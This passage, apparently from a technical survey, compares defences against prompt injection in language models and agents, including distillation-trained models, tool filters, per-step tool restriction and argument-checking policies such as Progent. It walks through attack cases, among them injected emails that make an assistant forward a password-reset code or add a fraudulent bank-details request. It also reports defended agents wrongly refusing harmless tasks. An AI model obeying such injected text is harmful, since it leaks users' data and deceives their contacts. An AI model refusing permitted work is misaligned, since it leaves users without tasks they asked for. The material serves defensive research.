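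Piet and colleagues describe a competitor with a similar aim, who injects an instruction to say the product is terrible and all ten reviews are negative. Their test would count neither attack. They also exclude adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model perform its own task wrongly.

The gap between the attacks tested and those an attacker would actually use matters most for classifiers. Someone who posts an abusive comment wants the toxicity detector to label it harmless, not to print "HACKED". They might surround the abuse with friendly sentences or misspell the worst words. Jatmo's 0% attack success rate on toxic comments and film reviews does not measure how often such tricks would work.

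What an attacker can achieve depends on the task. If he controls the entire input, he can get any output the model can produce. A classifier with two labels limits him to two answers, but he can make an English-to-French translator produce almost any French sentence by writing it in English. A summariser is nearly as easy to steer. A narrow task can therefore still have a very wide range of outputs, and a developer who passes those outputs to other software has to allow for all of them.

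Resistance to injection is still useful when the attacker controls only part of the input. If one of ten reviews is fake, it will count as one complaint among ten opinions in an accurate summary. A successful injection would let that review determine the whole summary. If injection fails, the attacker needs more fake reviews to gain more influence, which takes more work and gives the shop more chances to notice.

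### Degrees of narrowing

Single-task training is one of several ways to narrow what a model does. The table goes from the least restrictive to the most.

| Method | What the developer does | What the model can still produce |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tells a general model to refuse other requests | Anything the general model can |
| Refusal training | Trains a general model to refuse other requests | Anything the general model can, if an attack gets past the refusal |
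| Single-task tuning | Trains a base model on one task | Any text, using whatever abilities remain from pretraining |
| Training from fresh weights | Trains a model with random starting weights on one task | Any text, using only what the task data taught it |
| Fixed labels | Replaces text output with a choice from a list | One of the labels |

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared ways of making instruction-tuned models answer some kinds of request and refuse all others. In one experiment, they allowed a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to do six kinds of task, including summarising and judging sentiment, and used mathematics and programming as examples of what to refuse. They then tested it on requests in neither group, such as general knowledge questions.

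With only a system prompt, the model refused 42% of these unfamiliar requests. After fine-tuning on examples of refusal, it refused 95% of the mathematics and programming requests but only 28% of the unfamiliar ones. It had learned to refuse the kinds of requests it saw in training, but not other requests outside its task. Fine-tuning generally worked better with more varied examples.

A probe, a small classifier that accepts or rejects requests based on the model's internal activations, did better. It blocked 91% of the unfamiliar requests, but also 19% of the permitted ones. Circuit breakers train the model so that its internal processing breaks down on forbidden requests. They blocked 79% and wrongly rejected 10% of permitted requests, about the same as the system prompt alone.

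Yunis and colleagues also tried seven kinds of adversarial prompt, including a second, conflicting system prompt and an automated search for effective wordings. System prompts and fine-tuning on refusals did badly. Circuit breakers and probes did better, but Yunis and colleagues judged none of the methods close to perfect. They found a possible explanation in the models' activations. Fine-tuning on refusals had changed how the model represented only the last part of a prompt, while circuit breakers had changed how it represented the whole prompt.

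In these tests, the forbidden request came directly from the user. An indirect injection is harder to refuse because it arrives inside a permitted request. Summarising an email, for example, is within the model's scope whatever the email contains. Refusal training is therefore better at stopping customers from using a shopping assistant to write code than at stopping a stranger's email from hijacking a summariser.

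A classifier offers a firmer guarantee if ordinary code rejects any output that is not on a fixed list of labels. The student models that Piet and colleagues trained for classification still generated text, so they could in principle write anything.

### Why the student's starting weights matter

Two models can behave identically and still differ in what they have learned. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a paper on unlearning, which tries to remove an ability from a trained model. They trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained two student models to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

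Both students came to match the English-only model almost perfectly, so neither appeared able to process Korean. Lee and colleagues then trained each on Korean text for 500 steps. The student that started from the bilingual weights regained the language quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern when the unwanted ability was multiplication and division.

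A Jatmo student resembles the student with bilingual weights. It starts from a model trained on huge amounts of text, including requests and replies, and is then trained on only a few hundred examples. Much of its ability to follow instructions may therefore remain in its weights even if its outputs show no sign of it. However, Lee and colleagues recovered the hidden ability through further training, and their experiment does not establish that a prompt could do the same. Someone who sends an email cannot retrain the model that processes it. Suri and McCrae's results are more direct evidence because their attacks used only text.

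Starting from random weights would avoid this problem, but it takes far more data. Suri and McCrae used a dataset of about 400,000 tokens. Lee and colleagues used a billion, 2,500 times as many, to train their English-only model with just 100 million parameters. A summariser trained from scratch has to learn English as well as summarising, and if the developer teaches it English from ordinary web pages, its training data will again include requests and replies.

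Lee and colleagues also tested a compromise. They mixed random noise into the weights of a model whose unwanted ability they had already suppressed, then trained the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. More noise removes the ability more thoroughly, but the repair then takes more compute. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning the ability as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data did, and it took 60% to 80% as much compute. They did not test whether this method also reduces instruction following.

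Training on narrow data alone may fail even when there is plenty of it. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small neural networks to tell whether the number of ones in 16 particular positions of a bit string was odd or even. When the training also included the same problem for each of four groups of four positions, 27 of 40 networks learned the full task within two billion samples. When it included only the full task, none of the 40 did. They describe the task as contrived and point out that many specialised models do learn from narrow data. But if summarising depends on simpler language skills in a similar way, a developer may need broad training data to produce a good narrow model.

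Cutting down an existing model can take less compute than training a new one. Michaud and colleagues removed parts of Llama-3.2-1B and trained the remainder on documents containing Python code. For a given model size and amount of data, this worked better than distilling a new model from a larger teacher. After some further training, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python. They found no separate group of Python neurons to keep, and there may also be no separate group of instruction-following neurons for a developer to remove.

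In Michaud and colleagues' networks for the bit problem, removing everything that one task did not need often left another task partly recoverable. A training penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero solved this in the toy networks. They did not measure what their pruned language models could still do besides Python, so a developer who shrank a general model into an email summariser would still have to test whether it follows instructions.

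## Distillation that teaches a general model to ignore injections

A single-task model cannot follow the varied requests that users give a mail assistant. A developer who needs a general model can still use distillation, but to change only how the model responds to injected text. The teacher is the original model, which reads an input without the injection. The student is a copy that reads the same input with the injection added, and training brings its predictions closer to the teacher's. Ideally, the student would respond to an email containing an injection exactly as the original model would respond to the same email without it, and would keep all its other abilities.

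This comparison is possible during training because the developer adds the injections and keeps the clean versions. Once the student is in use, it has to rely on what it learned, because nobody has a clean version of an attacker's email.

### How SecOPD scores each token

Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, in this way. They used a set of 19,000 examples built from public requests that come with some data to work on. Each training step has four parts:

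1. The training code inserts an injection into the data, usually at the beginning or end. The user's request and the data are in separate messages with different tags.
2. The student reads this attacked input and writes a reply, z₁ to z_T.
3. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the clean input and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's reply.
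4. The training code makes each token more or less likely in future, depending on the signal A_t.

The signal is

A_t = log p_teacher(z_t | clean input, earlier tokens) − log p_student(z_t | attacked input, earlier tokens).

A_t is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. Training raises the student's probability for the token if A_t is positive and lowers it if A_t is negative. The average of A_t over all the tokens the student might write next is never above zero, and is zero only when the student and teacher make the same predictions.

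In one of Peng and colleagues' test cases, the user asks for an explanation of biodiversity, and the data contains an order to append the sentence "The season that comes after autumn is winter." Suppose the student explains biodiversity in the first half of its reply and obeys the attacker in the second. With invented probabilities, some of the scores might be:

| Part of the reply | Token | Student, attacked input | Teacher, clean input | A_t |
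|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to the user | "species" | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| Attacker's sentence | "The" | 0.70 | 0.02 | −3.56 |
| Attacker's sentence | "season" | 0.90 | 0.0001 | −9.10 |
| Attacker's sentence | "winter" | 0.99 | 0.97 | −0.02 |

Training leaves the explanation almost unchanged but strongly discourages the student from starting the attacker's sentence. The word "winter" is barely penalised, because the teacher is also given the earlier tokens of the reply, and after "The season that comes after autumn is" it too assigns "winter" a high probability. This does little harm, since the student won't reach that word if it has learned not to start the sentence.

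### Training with one score for the whole reply

Peng and colleagues compared SecOPD with Meta-SecAlign, the strongest earlier defence of this kind in their tests. It also puts untrusted data in a separate message, but it trains on pairs of complete replies. The preferred reply, y⁺, answers the user, and the rejected one, y⁻, carries out the injection. Training minimises

−log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]),

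where r(y) is the amount by which training has raised the log probability of reply y on the attacked input, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function. This method is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. A reply that serves both the user and the attacker fits neither role, so the model never trains on one.

GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, does train on the student's own replies, including mixed ones. In Peng and colleagues' version, another language model judges whether each reply follows the injection and gives the whole reply a single score. If the judge marks the biodiversity reply as hijacked, training makes the explanation less likely as well as the sentence about winter.

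*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) reports a new test of SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, in which two simple kinds of attack succeeded in 37.98% and 21.63% of cases. Models often did not follow the injection at first but obeyed it later in the same reply, which is a practical problem for these defences.

### How well SecOPD worked

The main test used SEP, a benchmark in which each injection asks for something with a recognisable answer, such as the name of the river that runs through London. The adaptive attack was PISmith, which trains a separate attacking model against each defended model. PISmith had ten tries at each of 1,024 cases, while the fixed attacks used six injections per case. Both kinds of attack were counted as succeeding on a case if any attempt worked.

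| Training | Success, fixed attacks | Success, PISmith | Average utility on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 88.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 88.1% |

Meta-SecAlign gave almost no protection against PISmith, although it blocked most fixed attacks. SecOPD was far more resistant, and its average utility matched that of the undefended model. Individual scores rose or fell slightly. For example, utility fell from 92.8% to 90.7% on AgentDojo without attacks and rose from 92.7% to 94.3% on competition mathematics.

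The true success rates may be somewhat higher, because Peng and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if two judge models agreed in all six of their votes. They checked 300 replies by hand and found no errors, but those replies came from fixed attacks.

It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from scoring each token, because the GRPO model was trained on a different mix of injections and Meta-SecAlign differs from SecOPD in more than its scoring. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) makes a better controlled comparison between DPO and a method that, like SecOPD, gives feedback at every token. With the same training data, both methods left attack success at 1.0% against fixed attacks on AgentDojo, but the token-level method preserved more utility.

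Peng and colleagues' evidence is much weaker for agents. On a newer version of AgentDojo with 949 security cases, attacks succeeded in 45 cases (4.7%) against SecOPD and 52 (5.5%) against Meta-SecAlign, a difference small enough to be chance. The attack was static, so the result does not show that a SecOPD agent can resist an adaptive attacker. The test setup also repeated the user's request to the agent, which is itself a defence.

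Attacks on SecOPD succeeded far more often than average in AgentDojo's Slack environment, at 24.8% compared with 0.5% in the office workspace. Under attack in Slack, the SecOPD agent completed only 50.5% of the user's tasks, while the undefended model completed 72.4%. Across all four environments, SecOPD completed 79.8% under attack and Meta-SecAlign completed 90.7%. An agent can therefore fail to complete the user's task even when it doesn't carry out the attacker's.

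SecOPD also trains the model to reason as if the injection were absent. The model therefore does not mention the attack in its reasoning, which could make attacks harder to notice for developers who monitor it.

### When the model should not ignore the text

A low attack success rate doesn't show whether a model treated the injected text as data or dropped it. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to distinguish the two. In one case, the user asks for a list of all the universities in a document that contains the injected question "What state is Stanford University in?" A hijacked model answers "California". A model that ignores the question leaves Stanford off the list, while one that treats it as data includes Stanford.

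Meta-SecAlign's 8-billion-parameter model obeyed only 0.7% of these insertions, compared with 49.1% for the undefended Llama model. But it ignored 26.1% of them, up from 7.7%. A translator that ignores insertions silently leaves out sentences. Hermon and colleagues reduced this problem by training the model further to prefer replies that keep the inserted text as data. On document editing, which this training did not include, the share of insertions it ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and it still obeyed fewer than 1%.

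One likely cause is that models learn to recognise the form of the training attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that fine-tuned defences sometimes rejected harmless tasks because of their position. Placing a task at the end of the input raised the rejection rate from below 10% to as high as 90%. Adding a single word common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%.

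Dhouib and colleagues found a related problem in agents. They asked an agent to change an account password, which required a verification code that a tool would send by email. The undefended model read the code and changed the password. A defended model stopped and asked the user for the code, even though it could read the inbox and had been told to finish without help.

If the user asks for a new password, a mail assistant should read the code from the inbox and enter it. But if the request came from a stranger's email, those same steps are close to what the attacker wants. A model that distrusts all guidance from its tools is safer against that email, though it also can't complete the reset the user asked for.

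### RAISED

Dhouib and colleagues designed RAISED to preserve this kind of helpful behaviour. The original model first invents 10,000 training tasks and solves them:

1. It writes a small simulated environment with three to six tools, a user request and code that checks whether the request has been fulfilled.
2. It tries to complete the request with the tools, and the training code keeps only successful runs.
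3. It writes injections for some of the tool outputs, without seeing the user's request.

Many of the tasks can be completed only by acting on legitimate guidance in a tool's output. For example, an error message may identify the correct record, or a payroll tool may return a notice that someone has to validate the timesheets first. Some of this guidance is worded like an injection so that the student cannot rely on wording alone.

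The student then reads these runs, half of them with the injections added, and learns to reproduce the predictions that the original model made on the clean versions. Training minimises

Σ KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ),

where qᵢ and pᵢ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the token at position i, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the two differ. RAISED compares the teacher's 256 most likely tokens individually and groups the rest together, while SecOPD compares only the token that the student wrote.

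Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Erase the Injected Region*, found that this fuller comparison can improve utility. They trained models to ignore injections in images, audio and video, using a teacher that received the same file with the injected part blanked out. On attacked audio, their 3-billion-parameter model answered 60.1% of questions correctly when trained on full sets of probabilities and 53.1% when trained on single tokens. No attack succeeded in either case, but all the attacks were static.

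RAISED lacks one advantage of SecOPD. Its student trains on the teacher's successful runs instead of its own replies, so it gets no practice with replies that have started to go wrong.

Dhouib and colleagues tested three open models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks may include helpful instructions from third parties. They trained Meta-SecAlign for fewer steps than its developers did, because longer training damaged other abilities. For one model, doubling the number of steps cut the score on a programming test from 64.6% to 13.4%.

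| Model and training | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: utility | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, none | 39.5% | 84.5% | 53.4% | 61.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B, Meta-SecAlign | 1.1% | 77.3% | 1.0% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B, RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 60.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, none | 11.7% | 48.5% | 17.6% | 25.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, Meta-SecAlign | 4.0% | 50.2% | 7.8% | 22.2% |
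| Nemotron-3-Nano, RAISED | 0.5% | 50.2% | 1.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, none | 5.8% | 88.7% | 4.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Meta-SecAlign | 1.9% | 88.7% | 1.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, RAISED | 0.9% | 87.3% | 0.1% | 68.3% |

RAISED's advantage is clearest on Gemma, where it lost less than two points of utility on AgentDyn, compared with 16 for Meta-SecAlign. The choice of training tasks explains part of this advantage. Utility on AgentDyn fell from 60.0% to 56.7% when Dhouib and colleagues stopped steering the generated tasks towards legitimate guidance and similar patterns.

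On Qwen, a much simpler defence did about as well as RAISED. Putting markers around tool outputs and telling the model not to follow instructions between them cut attack success to 0.9% on AgentDojo and 0.5% on AgentDyn, with higher utility than RAISED. The same markers did not help Gemma at all.

Dhouib and colleagues also examined 11 harmless tasks that required the agent to act on guidance from a tool. The original models and RAISED completed all 11. Meta-SecAlign left six unfinished, and ordinary fine-tuning on fixed replies left all 11 unfinished. These results are good evidence that some defences can make agents fail such tasks, but they don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose tasks that the original model completed and at least one defence did not.

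The RAISED paper does not claim that the method resists adaptive attacks. It reports trying PISmith, which in most runs never found a successful injection to learn from, and it rightly does not count a failed search as evidence of safety. RAISED may have a specific weakness to adaptive attacks, because its training injections are written without knowledge of the user's request, which a real attacker can often guess. For example, an attacker who expects an assistant to process invoices could present a change of bank details as a necessary step in paying one. This would look much like the guidance that RAISED teaches the model to follow.

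### Compared with a single-task model

Unlike Jatmo, SecOPD and RAISED preserve a general model's ability to do many tasks, but the model still follows instructions and has to distinguish the ones it should follow from injected ones. The application has to mark untrusted text correctly, and the model has to ignore instructions in that text even when the attacker's wording is unlike anything in its training. A single-task model doesn't have to learn this distinction, although Suri and McCrae's attacks sometimes succeeded anyway.

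The consequences of failure also differ. In the earlier example with invented costs, a misleading summary cost 50 and a stolen reset code cost 10,000. At those costs, the average loss per attack would be 12.50 for a single-task summariser that an attacker hijacks 25% of the time, and 900 for a general assistant that gives up the code 9% of the time.

SecOPD's 9% was measured on text replies, and nobody knows whether it would be higher or lower for an assistant with tools. If the rate were the same, an attacker who made ten tries at each of 500 users could expect 45 victims. Peng and colleagues say their results challenge the view that developers cannot rely on the model itself for security. But they warn that stronger attacks may break SecOPD, and recommend that developers still limit an agent's tools to those it needs.

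## Taking away tools and permissions

An agent affects the world only through its tools and what it tells its user. To send an email, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text such as `send_email(to="anna@example.com", body="See you at six")`. Ordinary code then reads the call and runs the function. If that code has no `send_email` function, or rejects the call under a rule, no email is sent, even if an attacker controls everything the model writes.

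This follows the security rule of least privilege, which is that a program should get only the permissions its current task needs. Giving an agent the user's login does not achieve this, because the login usually opens the whole account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is allowed to take there.

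Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training the model cannot replace such checks. A model can learn to recognise harmful text because the harm is in the text itself. A call that deletes user 7731 is different, since it is harmful only if nobody authorised it. In their notation, an action a stays within bounds if

auth(a) ⊆ A,

where auth(a) is the authority that the action uses and A is the authority that the user granted. They argue that a model cannot learn to respect A because A does not appear in its input.

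This goes too far, because the user's request is in the input and usually reveals a lot about A. Someone who asks for a summary of their mail has not authorised a bank transfer. But the model can misjudge A, and an attacker can influence its judgement, whereas no wording can change the result when code compares a call with a fixed rule. Li and Zhao also cite their earlier experiments, in which models kept to the authority they needed on fewer than 15% of requests, even with no attacker. One reason was that broad tools often need fewer arguments. For example, a tool that searches a whole account does not need a folder name.

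### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The coarsest way to apply least privilege is to remove an ability from a whole product or session. Willison's "lethal trifecta" helps to decide which ability to remove. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who can reach an agent with all three can tell the agent to find private data and send it to him. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

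Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes state or communicates externally

The rule is broader than the trifecta because "changes state" also covers attacks that steal nothing, such as deleting files or buying something. Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* reports that an agent that needs all three properties should run under supervision, such as human approval.

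Meta's own example is an assistant called Email-Bot, which reads new messages from various senders, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, as does the mail assistant with the password-reset code. A developer could remove any one of them, but each choice leaves the attacker something to try:

| Property removed | What the mail assistant can still do | What an attacker can still try |
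|---|---|---|
| A | Handle messages from senders the user trusts | Write from a trusted sender's hijacked account |
| B | Read one new message and reply to it, without access to the inbox or files | Make it send a fraudulent message in the user's name |
| C | Summarise mail and draft replies for the user to send | Make it mislead the user or put false statements in a draft |

A diagram accompanying the rule in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost of Meta's text, labels every combination of two properties "Safe". The table also shows that some of these combinations can be unsafe. An agent that reads public web pages and posts to a company's social media account could publish a phishing link without having any private data. An attack can also succeed without outward communication, as when Google's Gemini showed its user a false security warning from an email.

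One could defend the rule by counting the company's account as a sensitive system, which would give the posting agent all three properties. But then almost anything an attacker would want to change would be sensitive, and few useful agents would have only A and C. The rule makes more sense as a way to avoid only the highest-impact consequences of prompt injection, which is its stated aim.

Considering each session separately can miss an attack that spans more than one. Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page and saves a note, and a later session with access to the inbox reads that note. Each session seems to have only two properties, but the attacker's text has reached a session that can read private data. Developers therefore have to treat anything an exposed session wrote as untrusted.

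### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI offers users a switch that removes many of these abilities at once. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for organisations, and in June the company began extending it to personal accounts. The mode is optional, and OpenAI intends it for people who handle sensitive data. According to the help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, it has the following effects:

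| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Uses only stored copies of pages, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT cannot retrieve images from the web and may not show images in ordinary replies |
| Deep research | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Canvas, an editor for text and code | Users cannot let generated code access the network |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files for data analysis |
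| Connected apps, personal and self-serve business accounts | Blocks live access and write actions that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps, managed workspaces | Administrators decide which apps and actions to allow |

Most of these restrictions block ways of sending data out. When ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker cannot use a web address to send a reset code to their own server. The limits on images address the method that leaked mail from Superhuman AI.

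The mode does not stop injections from reaching the model. An instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, and OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode will stop data from escaping through an app, an unforeseen combination of features or a new technique. Neither the announcement nor the help page gives a measured attack success rate. The mode also does not change memory, file uploads or the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

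Apps remain a risk in managed workspaces because Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable them. OpenAI advises administrators not to allow write actions unless they can confirm that an attacker would not see the result. A comment on a public project page, for example, can leak data just as an email can. Read actions carry less risk of leaking data directly, but they can supply the private data that another tool leaks.

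The loss of usefulness is clear even without a measurement. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* describes the mode as removing most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. Users can turn it off for a single chat, which makes it easier to live with. But they are most likely to do so for tasks that need the web or an app, which are also the tasks that expose them to injections.

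OpenAI introduced a milder measure at the same time. It labels some network features "Elevated Risk" and explains the danger, but leaves the decision to the user.

### Choosing the tools for each task

A product-wide switch removes a tool even when the user has a good reason to use it. A developer can instead choose the tools for each task. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version of this, the tool filter, on AgentDojo. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, the model is given the user's request and a list of all the tools, and it selects those it will need. The software removes the rest. For a request to summarise mail, the model might select only the tool for reading mail. If one of the messages contained an injected instruction to send an email, the agent would have no tool for sending it.

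With GPT-4o, the filter cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 7.5%. It worked well because many user tasks only required the agent to read data, while the attacker's goal required it to change something, for example by sending a message. The results and the model are old, and the attacks were static, but the two weaknesses Debenedetti and colleagues identified do not depend on the model.

The model cannot always foresee which tools it will need. If the user asks it to do whatever is on Alice's to-do list, it has to read the list first. A strict tool filter then blocks the task, while a generous one leaves available tools that an attacker can use.

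The tools needed for the task may also be enough for the attack. To pay a bill, a banking agent needs a tool for transferring money, and that tool can also pay the attacker. This was true of 17% of the test cases, or about 107 of the 629. The measured attack success rate was lower than 17% because GPT-4o did not always obey the injection. If it had, even a filter that chose exactly the right tools would have failed in all of these cases.

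Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a problem that their benchmark did not cover. In a long conversation, the user may give the agent one task after another. An injection encountered during the first task could contain an instruction to wait until a later task makes the tool needed for the attack available. Clearing the agent's context between tasks would prevent this, but it would also remove useful information from earlier tasks.

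### Choosing again at every step

A tool that is necessary at one point in a task may be unnecessary for the rest of it. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, therefore restrict tools step by step. Their system first labels each tool as low-risk or high-risk. By default, tools that only read are low-risk and tools that change something are high-risk. At each step, the agent proposes one or more calls, and the system responds according to their labels:

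- If all the calls are low-risk, the agent can use any low-risk tool.
- If all are high-risk, the agent can use only the tools it has just proposed.
- If the calls are mixed, the agent can use only low-risk tools, and the high-risk calls have to wait.

A language model acting as judge then approves or rejects each high-risk call. It receives a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning.

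AgenTRIM relies on its judge more than the name "tool restriction" suggests. If a hijacked agent proposes only a transfer to the attacker, the second rule makes the transfer tool available, and only the judge can stop the call. The judge is a model, and another model writes its summary using the outputs of earlier tools, which may contain the attacker's text. AgenTRIM therefore combines a fixed restriction with a detector that an attacker might fool.

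Betser and colleagues compared their system with the tool filter and an undefended agent, all using GPT-4o. The figures are averages over five runs on AgentDojo with its static "important message" attack:

| System | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.1% | 60.4% | 24.3% |
| Tool filter | 62.8% | 56.9% | 4.6% |
| AgenTRIM | 77.1% | 69.2% | 2.3% |

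The tool filter's loss of 8.3 points without any attack directly measures the harm from blocking legitimate tasks. AgenTRIM's gain probably has little to do with security. The undefended agent often repeated the same call without making progress, while AgenTRIM's agent gets summaries that list what it still has to do. When Betser and colleagues removed the part that writes the summaries, utility fell significantly. AgenTRIM's extra model calls make it take about 1.85 times as long as the undefended agent and cost about twice as much.

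Most of the successful attacks on AgenTRIM came from a single injection, which told the agent to visit a web page. The tool that visits pages is read-only, so the call never went to the judge. The injection appeared in all 21 tasks in the Slack environment and worked about half the time, while attacks in the other environments and with other goals hardly ever succeeded. Visiting a page can leak data, so developers should not treat web access as low-risk just because it changes nothing on the user's side.

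Any method that selects tools also depends on knowing what the tools do. Agents usually learn this from written descriptions, and a tool's supplier can hide an instruction in them. Betser and colleagues' system runs each tool beforehand and writes a new description based on what it observes. In their tests with one agent framework, this cut the success rate of hidden instructions meant to trigger other tools to 0%.

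### Rules for individual calls

A rule based only on a tool's name cannot distinguish an email to a colleague from one to an attacker. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also checks the arguments of a call. It places a policy between the agent and its tools, made up of rules that each allow or forbid calls to one tool under certain conditions. A condition can require an exact value, limit a number or the length of a list, check whether a value is on a list, or match text against a pattern.

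For every call, ordinary code follows the same procedure:

1. It collects the rules for that tool.
2. It checks the rules that forbid calls first. If the conditions of one hold, it blocks the call.
3. It then checks the rules that allow calls. If the conditions of one hold, it runs the call.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

Blocking a tool call doesn't have to end the task. The developer can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message. By default, Progent returns a message that explains why the call was blocked and reminds the agent of the user's request, so that the agent can try another way to complete the task.

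Suppose the user tells the mail assistant, "Summarise today's mail and send the summary to anna@example.com." In a simplified version of Progent's notation, a policy that lets it send only to the address the user named could be:

```
allow read_inbox
allow send_email when to == "anna@example.com"
                  and cc.length == 0
                  and bcc.length == 0
```

The forwarding attack then fails as follows:

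1. The assistant calls `read_inbox`, which the first rule allows. The reset code and the attacker's message both enter the model's input.
2. The model follows the injected instruction and calls `send_email` with the attacker's address and the code.
3. The address is not Anna's, so the conditions of the second rule do not hold. No other rule covers the tool, and the code blocks the call.
4. The assistant receives the error message, returns to the user's request and sends the summary to Anna.

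Even when the model follows the injected instruction, the attacker does not get the code. This is the main advantage over a defence such as SecOPD, which works only if the model ignores the instruction.

The same policy allows other harmful calls. The attacker could write a message instructing the assistant to end its summary with the sentence "Our bank details have changed, please pay future invoices to this account." The call would go to Anna, with no one in copy, and satisfy every condition. Anna would receive a fraudulent request from an address she trusts. The policy could limit the length of the body, but no simple condition on free text separates an honest summary from a dishonest one. These rules also cannot detect whether the body contains the reset code from another email. Detecting this requires a system that tracks where data came from, such as CaMeL.

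Some requests weaken even the rule on addresses. If the user says "Answer everyone who wrote to me today", the policy has to allow mail to the attacker, who is one of those people. The assistant could then put the reset code in its reply to him.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the least privilege needed for the task, such as persuading an agent to prefer one hotel over another, or attacks that affect only the agent's text. They therefore left two hotel-preference attacks out of their AgentDojo tests, arguing that an attacker who controls a hotel's listing can achieve the same result by changing the information, without any injection. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it means the reported success rate covers only the kind of attack that Progent was designed to block.

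### Who writes the policy

A mail assistant gets a new request every few minutes, too often for anyone to write a policy by hand for each one. In Progent, an organisation, a developer or a user can write general rules that apply to every task, such as a ban on sending files outside the company, and a language model writes the rules for the particular task. The model is given only the user's request and the list of tools, so an attacker who controls an email cannot influence this first policy.

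For some tasks, the policy has to change partway through. In Shi and colleagues' main example, the user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. The first policy only allows the agent to find that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, which requires three more tools. One of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox. Both Alice's instruction and the injected one arrive in tool output, and following either one requires more permissions.

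Progent handles such updates in two stages. A model first decides whether the policy may need to change, based on the latest call but not its result. If so, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy. Ordinary code then compares the two policies. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. The update is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy P′ allows nothing that P did not. To check this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula. The solver looks for a call that P′ would allow and P would not. If no such call exists, Progent applies the update automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion and requires approval.

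In the example, adding the three tools is an expansion. Once the agent has learned the user's Slack name, restricting messages to that name is a narrowing. If the injection causes the model to add a tool for sending mail, the solver detects an expansion, and the attacker still needs someone to approve it. Shi and colleagues use the term monotonic confinement to mean that the set of allowed calls cannot grow without approval.

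The proof limits how a policy can grow, but does not show that the first policy was strict enough. Suppose the model had written the mail policy without the conditions on `cc` and `bcc`. An injection could ask the assistant to send Anna the summary with the reset code in the body and copy in the attacker. The first policy would already allow that call, so the solver would have nothing to detect.

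Li and Zhao found that models tend to use too much authority, which is a reason to expect such mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make errors when they write policies by hand, and that updates may relax the rules when tool results contain an attacker's text. The paper seems to describe an earlier version of Progent. The solver now prevents updates from relaxing the rules unless a person or an automatic setting approves the change.

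### What Progent achieved

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the author of the policies. They allowed all non-sensitive reading tools in advance and let the model write the remaining rules. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate depended on how the system handled updates:

| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
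| All updates approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

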